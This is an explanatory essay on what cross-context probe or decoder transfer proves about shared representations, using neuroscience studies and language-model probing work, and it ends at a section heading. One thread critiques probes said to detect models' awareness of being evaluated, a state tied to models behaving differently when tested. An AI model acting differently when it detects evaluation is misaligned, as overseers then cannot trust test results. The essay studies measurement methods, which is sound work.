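# What cross-context decoder generalization can prove about shared representations in language models

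## What it means for a decoder to transfer, and what "shared" could mean

A decoder is a simple classifier that predicts some property, called the target, from the internal activity of a brain or a language model. Language model researchers usually call it a probe. The context is whatever differs between two sets of recordings besides the target. For example, the target might be which fruit a person has in front of them, and the two contexts might be seeing the fruit and touching it. Sometimes a decoder trained in one context also works in another without retraining. Researchers call this cross-context transfer (in neuroscience, also cross-classification or cross-decoding), and they often conclude from it that the two contexts share a representation of the target. Neuroscientists have argued this way since at least 2005 and have disagreed for years about when the conclusion follows. The same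 argument is now common in research on language models.

Li, Bai and colleagues give a typical example in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (May 2026). They asked whether models track six "functional metacognitive states" about their own situation, including whether they are being tested, how capable they are and how much is at stake. For each state, they wrote pairs of prompts that put opposite sentences before the same question. For evaluation awareness, one sentence warns that the answer will be scored and the other mentions a friend asking casually. They trained probes to tell the two kinds of prompt apart on maths problems and multiple-choice knowledge questions, then applied the probes to short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They reported a mean accuracy of 81% across four Qwen models, though the scores they list average nearer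 79%; guessing would give 50%. They concluded from this that the probes had found a "task-general internal variable".

That may be true. How much of it the 81% supports depends on what a transfer test measures.

### From activity to a transfer score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes in and changes. A list of several thousand activations is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which a property may vary, and one or more directions span a subspace. Brain recordings have the same form. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and the pattern across many voxels is also a point in a space.

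A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Training adjusts the weights so that the sum falls on the correct side of the threshold for as many labelled examples as possible. Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer on the activations of the prompt's last token. They used 400 labelled prompts for each state and held back a fifth of them for testing. This test is essential because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples even when the activations contain no information about the target.

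What a decoder's success shows also depends on how the test examples differ from the training examples. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe a decoder that separates a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog. If it succeeds on new recordings for the same two pictures, that shows only that the activity differs between them, which is true even in the retina. If it succeeds on pictures of other cats and dogs, the activity contains some information about the category. Testing in a different domain, such as imagined animals after training on seen ones, gives evidence about whether the same code applies there.

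Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, gave this last kind of test its standard description. People see or touch apples and bananas. The researcher trains a classifier on brain activity from seeing, gives it unlabelled activity from touching, and counts how often it names the right fruit. Success within each sense does not guarantee success across them. In a 2008 experiment that Kaplan and colleagues review, Dinstein and colleagues recorded people performing and watching the hand shapes of rock, paper, scissors. In one parietal region a classifier could tell the shapes apart within performing and within watching, but failed when the researchers trained it on one and tested it on the other. The region might hold two intermingled populations of neurons, one for each. (A later study, with a better way of choosing voxels, did find transfer there, so a failed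 transfer is weak evidence of a separate code.)

Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting both directions, training on sight and testing on touch and the reverse, so that researchers can't pick the better one. They also recommend comparing the transfer score with the score within a single context, which acts as a "soft ceiling", and looking for confounds that occur in both contexts. For example, if apples attract more attention than bananas both by sight and by touch, a classifier can transfer by detecting attention, even without a shared code for fruit.

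The metacognition experiment has a confound of this sort. Li and colleagues put the same framing sentences before the SimpleQA questions as before the training questions, so a probe that responds to the words about scoring would transfer just as well as one that responds to an internal estimate that a test is under way. The result does count against a probe tuned to the look of maths problems, the rival explanation they set out to exclude, but not against one tuned to the wording of the framing sentences. It would help to know the transfer floor, meaning the score of a decoder that receives only simple features of the input, such as which words occur. With identical sentences in training and test, that floor is probably close to 100%. In the Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, a probe on the output of the first layer already separates "answer immediately" from "take your time" without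 error, as one would expect if the words themselves carried the signal.

Other work on evaluation awareness has run into the same problem, because benchmark questions tend to have a different layout from chat messages. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied layout and context separately in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and concluded that probe accuracy may reflect layout. Layout may not explain all of it, though. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes work by Devbunova in which a paired training design that breaks the link between format and context recovers a genuine signal of context. For a wider set of published claims, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) estimates a baseline by rerunning the analyses on static word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers, instead of a model's activations.

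The average also obscures problems with individual results. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the probe for perceived risk was perfect on the training tasks but fell to 50%, or chance, on SimpleQA. In the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, every transfer score is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that the test set had only a handful of questions. In the 14-billion-parameter model, transfer averaged 94%, above the 85% the probes reached on their own training tasks. This more likely means that the new prompts were easier to tell apart, although Li and colleagues count it in favour of a general state. The proper ceiling for transfer would be the score of a probe trained and tested on SimpleQA itself.

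### How much transfer a small overlap can produce

If there were no confounds, how similar would two codes have to be for a decoder to transfer between them? A small calculation gives a rough idea.

Suppose the target has two classes, "yes" and "no". In context A, the activations for "yes" are centered one unit from the origin along a direction u_A, and those for "no" are centered one unit in the opposite direction. Context B has the same arrangement along a direction u_B, at an angle t to u_A. The scatter around each center is Gaussian with standard deviation s in every direction. The best decoder for context A projects an activation onto u_A and classifies it as "yes" if the result is positive. It errs only when noise pushes the projection across zero, so its accuracy is Φ(1/s). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number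 of standard deviations.

Now apply this decoder in context B. The "yes" examples lie one unit along u_B, and only cos t of that unit falls along u_A. The noise along u_A is still s. So:

transfer accuracy = Φ(cos t / s)

With s = 0.5 and cos t = 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees), accuracy is about 98% within each context and about 73% on transfer. Transfer accuracy would almost always be significantly better than chance in a test on a hundred examples. Yet the two directions are mostly different, since only 9% of the squared distance between the class means in context B lies along the direction the decoder uses.

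| Noise (s) | cos t | Within-context accuracy | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 98% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 98% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | nearly 100% | 93% |
| 1.67 | 1 | 73% | 73% |

The last two rows show why a transfer score is weak evidence about overlap unless one compares it with the within-context ceiling. With little noise, the same pair of mostly different directions gives 93% transfer, which most readers would take for a shared code. With a lot of noise, a perfectly shared code gives 73%. In this simple setting, one can calculate the angle from the ceiling and the transfer score. A ceiling of 98% and a transfer score of 73% correspond to 2 and 0.6 standard deviations, so cos t = 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. This calculation assumes equal noise and equally separated classes in both contexts. It fails when the ceiling is near 100%,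 as it is for the two largest Qwen models that Li and colleagues tested, because one cannot recover the number of standard deviations from a perfect score.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the general version in terms of AUROC, the probability that a decoder scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the gap between the two class means along the decoder's direction, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the scores within each class follow a bell curve, then AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2). In the example, SNR is 1.2, so the transfer AUROC is 0.80.

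Real activations vary far more along some directions than along others, so the plain angle between two probes can mislead. Across eight general text-classification datasets, Ying and colleagues found that the plain cosine between probes accounted for only 6% of the variation in transfer AUROC. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data, which gives little weight to directions along which the data barely vary, accounted for 93% or more in every condition they tried. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) had reported a similar contrast for probes of truth. Computing the weighted cosine requires labelled data from the new context, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

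*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports results close to the numbers in the example. The experiment gave Gemma-3-27B a set of personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist, and trained a separate probe under each, as well as under the default assistant, to predict which tasks the model would choose. Between personas, the probes' weights had an average cosine of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31, yet a probe trained on one persona predicted another's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44. Differently weighted probes can pick out equivalent features, so Gilg and colleagues warn against reading this as a case of mostly different directions with some overlap. This can happen, Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain, when a voxel with no information about the target receives a large weight because it helps to cancel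 noise in a voxel that does carry information. The angle t in the formula is between codes, and it equals the angle between two trained probes only when the noise is the same in all directions, as the example assumed. Neither good transfer nor a low cosine between probes is therefore enough to establish whether two codes are the same.

### Four claims under one word

The statement that two contexts share a representation can mean at least four things, in rising order of strength:

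1. Alignment: some decodable information about the target lies along the same directions in both contexts.
2. Invariance: the representation of the target does not change when the context changes.
3. Shared use: later stages of the system draw on the same subspace in both contexts.
4. Shared mechanism: the same computation produces the target in both contexts.

Transfer supports alignment when it is above both chance and the floor set by wording. The worked example satisfies alignment at 73% but fails invariance badly. To support invariance, transfer has to come close to the ceiling. Direct tests for differences between the codes also help, and neuroscientists have developed such tests for visual cortex. The order is only rough, because a later stage could use the small common part of two otherwise different codes. Use would then be shared even though the representation as a whole is not.

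Shared mechanism is a stronger claim still, because different processes can produce the same representation. A person can recognise an apple by sight or by touch. Even if both produced exactly the same pattern of activity, the processing from the retina to that pattern would have little in common with the processing from the fingertips. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that decoding reveals "the products, not the process". A variable that is "task-general" in Li and colleagues' sense modulates reasoning whatever the task, so it requires shared use. Their transfer score supports alignment at most, and the repeated framing sentences make it unclear what is aligned.

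### The decoder's dictum

The argument from transfer builds on a simpler one, which infers representation from decoding. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call it the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the patterns represent that information. They use "represent" in a fairly modest sense, to mean that the patterns carry the information and do their job in the system because they carry it.

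The dictum is reasonably motivated. If one brain region sends information to another in the joint activity of many neurons, the receiving region must be able to extract it. A neuron that adds up weighted inputs resembles a linear classifier, so the receiving region should be able to extract whatever a linear classifier can.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false, and they object to its last step. Linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning they exploit any difference between the conditions that a weighted sum can capture, including differences that the brain does not use. Researchers rarely know which difference a classifier used. For example, they note that most cells in the visual region V5, or MT+, respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in primary visual cortex (V1) do. Yet in one fMRI study, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy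 from V1 and 65% from V5. Classifiers can also miss information that the brain represents. Single-cell recordings in macaques show that certain patches of cortex strongly represent the identity of faces, but classifiers could not decode identity from fMRI of those patches.

Transfer partly answers the objection. A quirk of the recordings in context A doesn't help a decoder in context B, so a decoder that transfers has passed a harder test than one that works only where it was trained. But a decoder can still transfer by relying on a difference common to both contexts, or on information that nothing downstream uses.

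Ritchie and colleagues propose tying the structure of the activity to behaviour, because behaviour depends on how the brain decodes its own signals. They don't think a correlation with behaviour is enough. Activity in V1 predicts whether people experience a certain visual illusion, but that could be merely because V1 influences later stages. They want a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the geometry of the activity. Signal detection theory, for instance, implies that people decide faster about stimuli far from a category boundary. Two studies by Carlson, Ritchie and their co-authors found that reaction times fell with distance from the classifier's boundary. In such cases, the format of the decoded information predicts the behaviour.

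Gilg and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model. Under the default assistant persona, their probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. Under a persona with cruel preferences, the order reversed, consistent with the model's choices. A probe trained for the same purpose on a separate text-encoding model kept the original order. The reversal appeared in Gemma-3-27B, but only at one of the two positions they tested. In a larger Qwen model, the difference shrank but did not reverse.

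Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, applied the lessons of this debate to machine learning. They mainly recommend deciding what a probe is for before building it, and they distinguish five purposes: testing whether a feature is predictable at all, comparing sets of features, guiding interventions, testing whether later processing could use a feature, and discovering structure. The purpose determines how powerful the probe can be. A probe of unlimited power can recover from an early stage anything that a later stage contains, which neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina", so its success doesn't show where the processing takes place. A linear probe avoids this problem, but it only approximates what the next layer can use, because most steps between layers in a language model are nonlinear.

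The purpose also determines whether to use an encoder or a decoder. A decoder predicts features from activations, while an encoder predicts activations from features. Ivanova and colleagues point out that only the encoder shows how much of the activity a feature accounts for. The two methods can give very different results. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a decoder could still extract phonetic features from the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, although an encoder showed that those features accounted for a negligible share of the variance. A decoder that transfers may be relying on a similarly small share.

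### Swapping activity instead of reading it

Ivanova and colleagues state explicitly that probing is correlational. A probe's score depends on the activations at one layer, so deleting every later layer would not change it. A probe therefore cannot establish shared use, however well it transfers.

With a language model, researchers can change the activations and watch the output. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first adds the first two, holds that sum in a certain part of its activations, and then adds the third. To test this, researchers run the model on a source input, 4 + 5 + 6, and copy the part that supposedly holds 4 + 5. They then run it on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, replace the corresponding part with the copy, and let the remaining layers finish. If the proposal is right, the model should output 9 + 3 = 12, rather than 6 or 15, the correct answers to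 the two original sums. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines this procedure as an interchange intervention. Researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the prediction, which *PLOT* (2026) and similar work call interchange intervention accuracy.

The swapped part can be a subspace of the activations rather than a set of individual units. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a distributed version of the swap, which re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, swaps the values of some coordinates, and converts the result back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns suitable coordinates by gradient descent. It finds a match, called a causal alignment, between a variable in the explanation and a subspace of the activations. To test shared use, one finds the subspace in context A and performs the swaps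 in context B. If the output changes there as predicted, later layers respond to that subspace in B as well.

In practice, a probe can decode a state accurately even when its direction has little influence on the model's behaviour. Gilg and colleagues tested influence by steering, a cruder intervention that adds the probe's direction to the activations. In Gemma-3-27B, steering moved the probability that the model would choose a given task across almost its whole range. In a pilot on Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe was slightly more accurate, but the effect of steering was about fifteen times smaller. Li and colleagues found something similar with audience expertise, the state that distinguishes writing for a researcher from writing for a small child. Steering along its probe direction had almost no effect in four of their five models, and in the fifth it shifted behaviour in the wrong direction.

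They also added all six directions at once while the models answered SimpleQA questions, which is closer to a test of shared use. In the 30-billion-parameter model, five of the six behaviours shifted as predicted, and they stress that this number had risen with model size up to that point. If each result were a coin toss, five or more of the six would match the prediction about one time in nine. Across all five models, behaviours shifted as predicted in 16 of 30 cases.

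Interventions also have limits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance (whether changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component does). When researchers briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch, its singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The brief silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so its effect was a poor guide to the region's own function. Similarly, when researchers remove some of a language model's attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from one input to the next. A weak effect therefore does not prove that the heads had been doing nothing.

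## Position and orientation in visual cortex: transfer where the code is known to differ

A transfer test is hard to check, because researchers mostly use it in brain regions whose code they don't know. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, tried it in primary visual cortex (V1), where neuroscientists already knew how position and orientation are encoded. Each V1 neuron responds to a small region of the visual field, and most also prefer edges of a particular orientation. If a patch of horizontal stripes turns vertical without moving, many of the neurons that had been signalling its position stop responding and others start. The representation of position therefore changes with orientation, and vice versa, so a sound test should not find either of them invariant.

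Soto and Narasiwodeyar place codes on a continuum from invariant to context-specific. A context-specific code changes completely when the context does. They call codes nearer the invariant end "tolerant" and codes nearer the context-specific end "sensitive", and they class V1's codes for position and orientation as sensitive.

### Transfer in five participants

In Soto and Narasiwodeyar's study, five people in an fMRI scanner viewed striped patterns, called gratings, through a wedge-shaped window. The window had four possible positions and the stripes had four possible orientations, giving sixteen combinations. To keep their eyes still, participants watched a small ring at the center of the screen and reported which side a gap was on. Each person spent about eight hours in the scanner and saw most combinations about 135 times in the test runs alone, which provided enough data to treat each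 participant as a separate experiment.

They first made position the target and orientation the context. They trained a linear classifier on gratings of a single orientation to distinguish top right from bottom left, then tested it on all four orientations. Accuracy was close to perfect, and transfer was significantly better than chance in every participant and every test (p < .001). Under the usual interpretation of cross-classification, this would mean that V1 represents position independently of orientation.

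They then swapped the roles, training a classifier to identify the orientation at one position and testing it at all four. This was much harder because fMRI picks up orientation in V1 only faintly. In two of the ten analyses, the classifier failed even at the position where it was trained, so there was no above-chance accuracy to compare transfer against. Two of the remaining eight showed significant transfer. That many false positives would be unusual at a 5% error rate. Soto and Narasiwodeyar give p = .051, but this is the probability of exactly two in eight. The probability of two or more, which is the usual p-value, is .057. Eight analyses are too few to support a strong conclusion either way, so the argument rests mainly on the position result.

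Cross-classification tests the null hypothesis that the code is completely specific. Soto and Narasiwodeyar acknowledge that a minority of V1 neurons respond to position whatever the orientation, so this null hypothesis is false and rejecting it was correct. But it is a mistake to infer from this that the code is invariant, or even tolerant. *Familiarity Processing through Faces and Names* makes this inference explicitly when it says that if a classifier trained on one category of stimuli works on another, researchers can draw inferences about a region's role in "representing abstract or invariant information". In V1, the code is not invariant, but the weaker claim of alignment is true, since roughly the same voxels respond to the top right whatever the orientation of the stripes.

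### How a voxel hides the difference

Each voxel in this study was a cube 2.4 millimetres wide, and its signal reflects the combined activity of a great many neurons. The position that neurons prefer varies smoothly across V1, on about the scale of a voxel, so stimuli at different positions produce different patterns across voxels. But preferred orientation varies over less than a millimetre, so a single voxel contains neurons with every preference.

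Suppose there are only two voxels, and each active neuron adds one unit to its voxel's signal. Some neurons are active only when the stripes are horizontal. In the first voxel, 30 of these respond to the top right and 10 to the bottom left; in the second, the numbers are reversed. Other neurons are active only when the stripes are vertical, and their numbers in each voxel are the same. A grating in the top right then produces the signals (30, 10) whether its stripes are horizontal or vertical, and a grating in the bottom left produces (10, 30). A decoder trained to classify the position of horizontal gratings will also classify the position of every vertical grating correctly, even though no neuron is active for both orientations.

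Pooling can therefore make a specific code look invariant. Soto, Vucovich and Ashby (2018) proved in *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations* that it can't make an invariant code look specific. If the code for position is invariant, a given position produces the same distribution of neural activity at every orientation. The voxel signals are a fixed function of that activity plus noise, and the decoder's output is a fixed function of the voxel signals, so the output also has the same distribution at every orientation.

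The reverse doesn't hold, because a linear readout can give the same output for different patterns of neural activity. Suppose the average activity for a stimulus in the top right differs between two orientations by δ, a list of numbers with one entry per neuron. The output of a linear readout with weights b then differs by b·δ, the sum of each entry multiplied by its weight. For any δ, infinitely many choices of b make this sum zero. In the two-voxel example, δ has 80 non-zero entries because 40 neurons stop firing and 40 others start, but these changes cancel within each voxel.

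The proof assumes that the measurement works the same way in both contexts. This assumption can fail with fMRI, because researchers estimate neural activity from a slow change in blood oxygen whose shape depends on things like stimulus duration and stress. If these factors differ between contexts, an invariant code could look different. Soto and Narasiwodeyar advise designing studies to keep them the same. Apart from this, only ordinary statistical error can produce false evidence against invariance, at the usual rate of 5%. False evidence against specificity can come from statistical error or from pooling.

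Another method of analysis would not help much, because the two patterns of voxel activity are similar. Soto and Narasiwodeyar expect the same problem with methods that measure the similarity of patterns instead of decoding them, and with other recordings that add up the activity of many neurons, such as EEG. They recommend treating any claim of invariance based on such data as tentative until someone has recorded the neurons directly.

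### Testing against both extremes

Their remedy is to run a second test on the same data, this time with invariance as the null hypothesis, and to read the two results together:

| | Transfer not significant | Transfer significant |
|---|---|---|
| **Test against invariance not significant** | Inconclusive | Tolerance or invariance likely |
| **Test against invariance significant** | Specificity or sensitivity likely | Inconclusive |

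The simplest test against invariance compares accuracy in the new context with accuracy in the training context. Soto and Narasiwodeyar call this test classification accuracy invariance. It worked well for orientation, where accuracy fell sharply at new positions. It detected a change in all eight usable analyses, which changed the two false positives to "inconclusive" and gave the correct verdict for the other six. For position, it detected no change in any participant because accuracy was near its maximum at every orientation.

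For each recording, a linear classifier computes a decision value, which measures how far the activity lies from the boundary between the two classes, and on which side. Accuracy depends only on the side. Suppose that gratings in the top right have an average decision value of 3 at the training orientation and 2 at another, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the boundary is at zero. Accuracy is practically 100% at both orientations, but the two distributions overlap by only about 32%, so the activity clearly differs between them.

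The decoding separability test compares these whole distributions. For each position, Soto and Narasiwodeyar estimate a smooth curve for the decision values at the training orientation, p₁(z), and another for the values at a new orientation, p₂(z). They measure the area between the curves:

L1 = ∫ |p₁(z) − p₂(z)| dz

They add up these areas for the two positions. To see how large the total would be by chance, they shuffle the orientation labels 5,000 times and recalculate the total each time. They reject invariance if the real total is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

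This test found violations in 17 of the 20 position analyses, with at least one in every participant. Because transfer also succeeded, those 17 are inconclusive, which Soto and Narasiwodeyar rightly prefer to a false claim of invariance. They say less about the other three, where transfer was significant but the test against invariance was not. For these, the table gives "tolerance or invariance likely", which is wrong. If the accuracy test had been used instead of decoding separability, the table would have given the wrong verdict for all 20.

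For orientation, the decoding separability test did slightly worse than the accuracy test. It found violations in eight of ten analyses, but none in one participant. Soto and Narasiwodeyar suggest the accuracy test for smaller datasets because estimating a whole distribution takes more data than estimating one percentage, but the accuracy test misses differences near the ceiling.

The weak point of the table is its top right cell, where a positive conclusion rests on a failure to find a difference. Soto and colleagues had themselves shown that equal distributions of decision values give no information about whether the underlying codes are equal. The 2023 paper argues that because both tests use the same data with the same noise, if the data were good enough to reject specificity, then a failure to reject invariance means the code is probably nearer the invariant end. This would be reasonable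 if the two tests were equally sensitive, but the paper's simulations show that they may not be.

### Two simulations

The evidence from V1 is open to some dispute because V1's code isn't completely specific, so Soto and Narasiwodeyar also simulated codes that were. Their model has ten "channels", each representing a group of neurons with similar preferences. A channel responds most strongly to one orientation and less to others, with random variation from trial to trial. The activity of each of 100 voxels is a sum of the channel responses, weighted differently for each voxel, plus measurement noise.

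In the first simulation, the channels in one context were evenly spaced and identical in shape, while those in the other had random preferences, heights and widths, so the two codes had nothing systematic in common. Soto and Narasiwodeyar then chose the second context's voxel weights to make its voxel patterns as similar as possible to those of the first. A classifier trained in the first context transferred to the second far more often than the nominal 5% rate, at every noise level where it could decode at all.

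Adding the accuracy test helped only partly. At moderate noise, where the classifier chose correctly among four stimuli 40% to 60% of the time, the joint procedure still often concluded, wrongly, that the code was tolerant. Noise had weakened the accuracy test faster than it had weakened the transfer test. With decoding separability, the procedure never made that mistake, and it detected the difference in nearly every run, even when noise reduced accuracy to chance. Soto and Narasiwodeyar warn that this overstates how well it works on real data, as their own three misses suggest.

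The second simulation is more realistic, because its voxel weights are not chosen to produce a false result. Two separate populations have the same range of preferences, but one responds only in the first context and the other only in the second, much as in the two-voxel example. The second population's weights are those of the first plus random changes. When the changes were small, transfer alone led to a false conclusion of invariance almost every time. When their standard deviation was five times the average weight, it still did so about 30% of the time. With changes that large, the two populations' weights correlate at only about 0.1, judging from the sizes in the paper, so a small overlap is again enough for transfer. The accuracy test again removed only some of the errors. Decoding separability removed them all, giving mostly "inconclusive" for small changes and mostly the right answer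 for large ones.

### Whether "0.8" means most

Soto and Narasiwodeyar also try to calculate how common the problem is. This argument is weaker than the rest of the paper.

Take the first simulation, with four stimuli and ten channels in each of two contexts. A voxel has one weight for each channel, making 20 in all. It looks perfectly invariant if each stimulus produces the same average signal in both contexts. For stimulus s, this means

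f₁(s)·w₁ = f₂(s)·w₂

where f₁(s) and f₂(s) are the average responses of the ten channels in each context, and w₁ and w₂ are the voxel's weights for them. Four stimuli give four such equations in 20 unknown weights. Each equation removes one degree of freedom, so the solutions form a space of 16 dimensions. Soto and Narasiwodeyar divide 16 by 20 to get 0.8, and conclude that "the large majority of the possible measurement models" lead to false invariance.

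That doesn't follow, because weights drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy the four equations with probability zero, and they would have to satisfy them in all 100 voxels. Similarly, a point chosen at random in a room has no chance of lying exactly on a flat sheet hanging there, even though the sheet has two of the room's three dimensions.

With S stimuli and C channels in each context, the figure equals 1 − S/(2C), as long as there are fewer stimuli than weights and the equations are independent. Because it depends only on S and C, all 200 randomly generated codes gave exactly the same value. The figure shows that weights producing false invariance exist in nearly all realistic designs, but it does not measure how often they occur.

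A decoder can transfer even when the match between contexts is only rough. Rough matches could well be common, but counting dimensions doesn't measure how common they are. To find out, one would have to draw weights at random and count how often a decoder transfers. The second simulation comes closest to doing this, although it gives both populations the same range of preferences. Soto and Narasiwodeyar use the calculation to recommend testing more values of the target, which still seems like sound advice. Each added value is one more condition that the weights have to meet, so an accidental match becomes less likely.

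### What carries over to language models

Soto and Narasiwodeyar limit their claims to indirect or aggregate measures of neural activity, so extending them to language models is an inference, not their finding. The problem may seem to disappear in language models, because researchers can read every activation directly, with almost no measurement noise. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) found that rerunning a model doesn't always reproduce the stored activations exactly, but this changed the accuracy of its decoders by at most 2.2 percentage points.

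However, many researchers reintroduce pooling during analysis by averaging activations over all the tokens in a text. Suppose a model marks a sentence as false at the verb in one context and at the full stop in another, using the same direction both times. The averages would be identical, but a later stage that uses only the activations at the full stop would have the information in just one context. Reducing the activations to their main directions of variation before training a probe has a similar effect, because it removes any difference along the discarded directions.

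The probe itself is the most drastic reduction, from thousands of numbers to one. Soto and colleagues point out that a linear readout of this kind always maps many different patterns to the same value, even with perfect recordings. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for a medium-sized model, a direction chosen at random picks up about one sixty-fourth of the length of any given difference. A trained probe's direction isn't random, but if its training data came from one context, they contained no information about how the contexts differ, so the probe could easily miss most of a large difference.

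Researchers can undo all of this, unlike the pooling in a voxel, because they still have the full activations. A third simulation by Soto and Narasiwodeyar suggests how much this access helps. They built an index of how much the activity in two contexts overlaps. When they calculated it from the simulated neurons, it tracked the true amount of change fairly well (a correlation of −0.77). They also estimated it from voxels in two ways. The estimate from a decoder trained to identify the context captured only 14% of the variation in the neuron-level index, and the estimate from a decoder trained on the target, as in transfer studies, captured essentially none.

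Comparing activations directly raises a different problem, because a language model's activations also reflect the wording, topic and layout of its input. Strict invariance, in which the whole distribution stays the same, is therefore almost certain to be false for any two contexts with different text. Often the context shifts all the activations but leaves the difference between "yes" and "no" unchanged. Most researchers would accept that as a shared representation of the target, but it would violate decoding separability.

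Suppose the decision values average 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a new context, both averages rise by 0.5. Accuracy falls from 98% to 92%, because more of the "no" examples cross the boundary. AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on how the examples rank. A large enough shift would put every example on the same side of the boundary, so accuracy would be 50% even though the probe still ranked the examples almost perfectly. This could be why Li and colleagues' perceived-risk probe fell to chance on new questions. According to the lookup table, such a collapse is a sign of a specific code, but accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish a specific code from a shift.

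A better null hypothesis for language models might be pattern difference invariance, Soto and colleagues' term for when the difference between the patterns for "yes" and "no" is the same in every context. A uniform shift in the patterns doesn't change this difference. Soto and colleagues prefer decoding separability for brain data, partly because the existing test for pattern differences assumes that activity is normally distributed with the same spread in every condition. That assumption may also fail for language model activations, but researchers can at least check it.

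### When there is too much data

Sample size creates another difficulty. A brain experiment might have about a hundred recordings per condition, whereas a language model can easily supply 10,000. With enough data, a researcher can reject almost any extreme hypothesis, such as complete specificity or perfect invariance.

Imagine a probe with a within-context ceiling of 98%. In one case its transfer accuracy is 52%, barely above chance, and in another it is 97%. The table below applies the joint test to each, using accuracy to test against invariance:

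| Transfer accuracy | Examples per context | Verdict of the joint test | Drop from the ceiling (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 135 | Specificity or sensitivity likely | 39 to 53 points |
| 52% | 10,000 | Inconclusive | 45 to 47 points |
| 97% | 135 | Tolerance or invariance likely | −2 to 4 points |
| 97% | 10,000 | Inconclusive | 0.6 to 1.4 points |

With 135 examples, the joint test distinguishes the two cases. With 10,000, its result is the same for both, even though the last column shows that the researcher knows far more about each. Real results can fall into the same cell. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes for grammaticality succeeded less often across languages than within a single language in all five models, but every model had some that succeeded across languages. This is evidence against both extremes, and the important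 quantity is the size of the drop.

Reporting the size of the drop and comparing it with a margin chosen beforehand solves this problem, and more data then leads to firmer conclusions. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The researcher chooses a margin below which a difference is too small to matter, and the null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large. Rejecting the null hypothesis establishes equivalence. At the usual 5% level, this happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. With a margin of three points, the last row of the table is equivalent to the ceiling, while the row above it is undecided. By the same rule, 52% on 10,000 examples is equivalent to chance.

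Some work on language models already uses this approach for other questions. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether models can report tampering with their activations. Because even a trivial effect would be statistically significant with more than 11,000 pairs of trials, he reported the smallest margin the data support and concluded that any advantage over guessing is below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) includes a comparison that is statistically significant (p = 0.017) yet equivalent within two points. *Suitability Filter* (2025) is the closest match to a transfer test, since it checks whether a classifier's performance on new data stays within a set margin of its performance on the original data.

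Choosing the margin takes some judgement. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared linear with nonlinear probes using a margin of 0.03, twice its tolerance for variation among a model's best layers. For transfer, one could similarly measure how much a probe's score varies between two samples from the same context, and treat any smaller difference as no drop.

Even equivalent accuracy would not establish an invariant code. The position decoder in V1 was about equally accurate at every orientation, but its decision values still differed.

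A large number of examples can also give a false sense of precision. Knopov and Shvai compare training methods and show that a larger test set does not reduce the variation between training runs. In one of their cases, establishing equivalence within 0.01 AUROC would have taken about twelve runs per method, but the original study had two. For transfer between contexts, the unit that corresponds to a training run is probably the context. Ten thousand questions with the same two framing sentences give a narrow interval for those two sentences, but little evidence of how the probe would do with a third.

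## Physical pain, others' pain and rejection: transfer through a third factor

Studies of pain face the same confound as the apples and bananas that differed in how much attention they attracted. Painful heat is more arousing, attention-grabbing and unpleasant than gentle warmth, and a photo of a crushed finger differs from one of an intact finger in the same ways. A decoder trained to distinguish painful heat from warmth could therefore pick out the crushed finger by detecting arousal. Third factors like this are central to a long dispute over whether physical pain, the sight of other people in pain and social rejection share a neural representation.

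### Why overlapping activity was not enough

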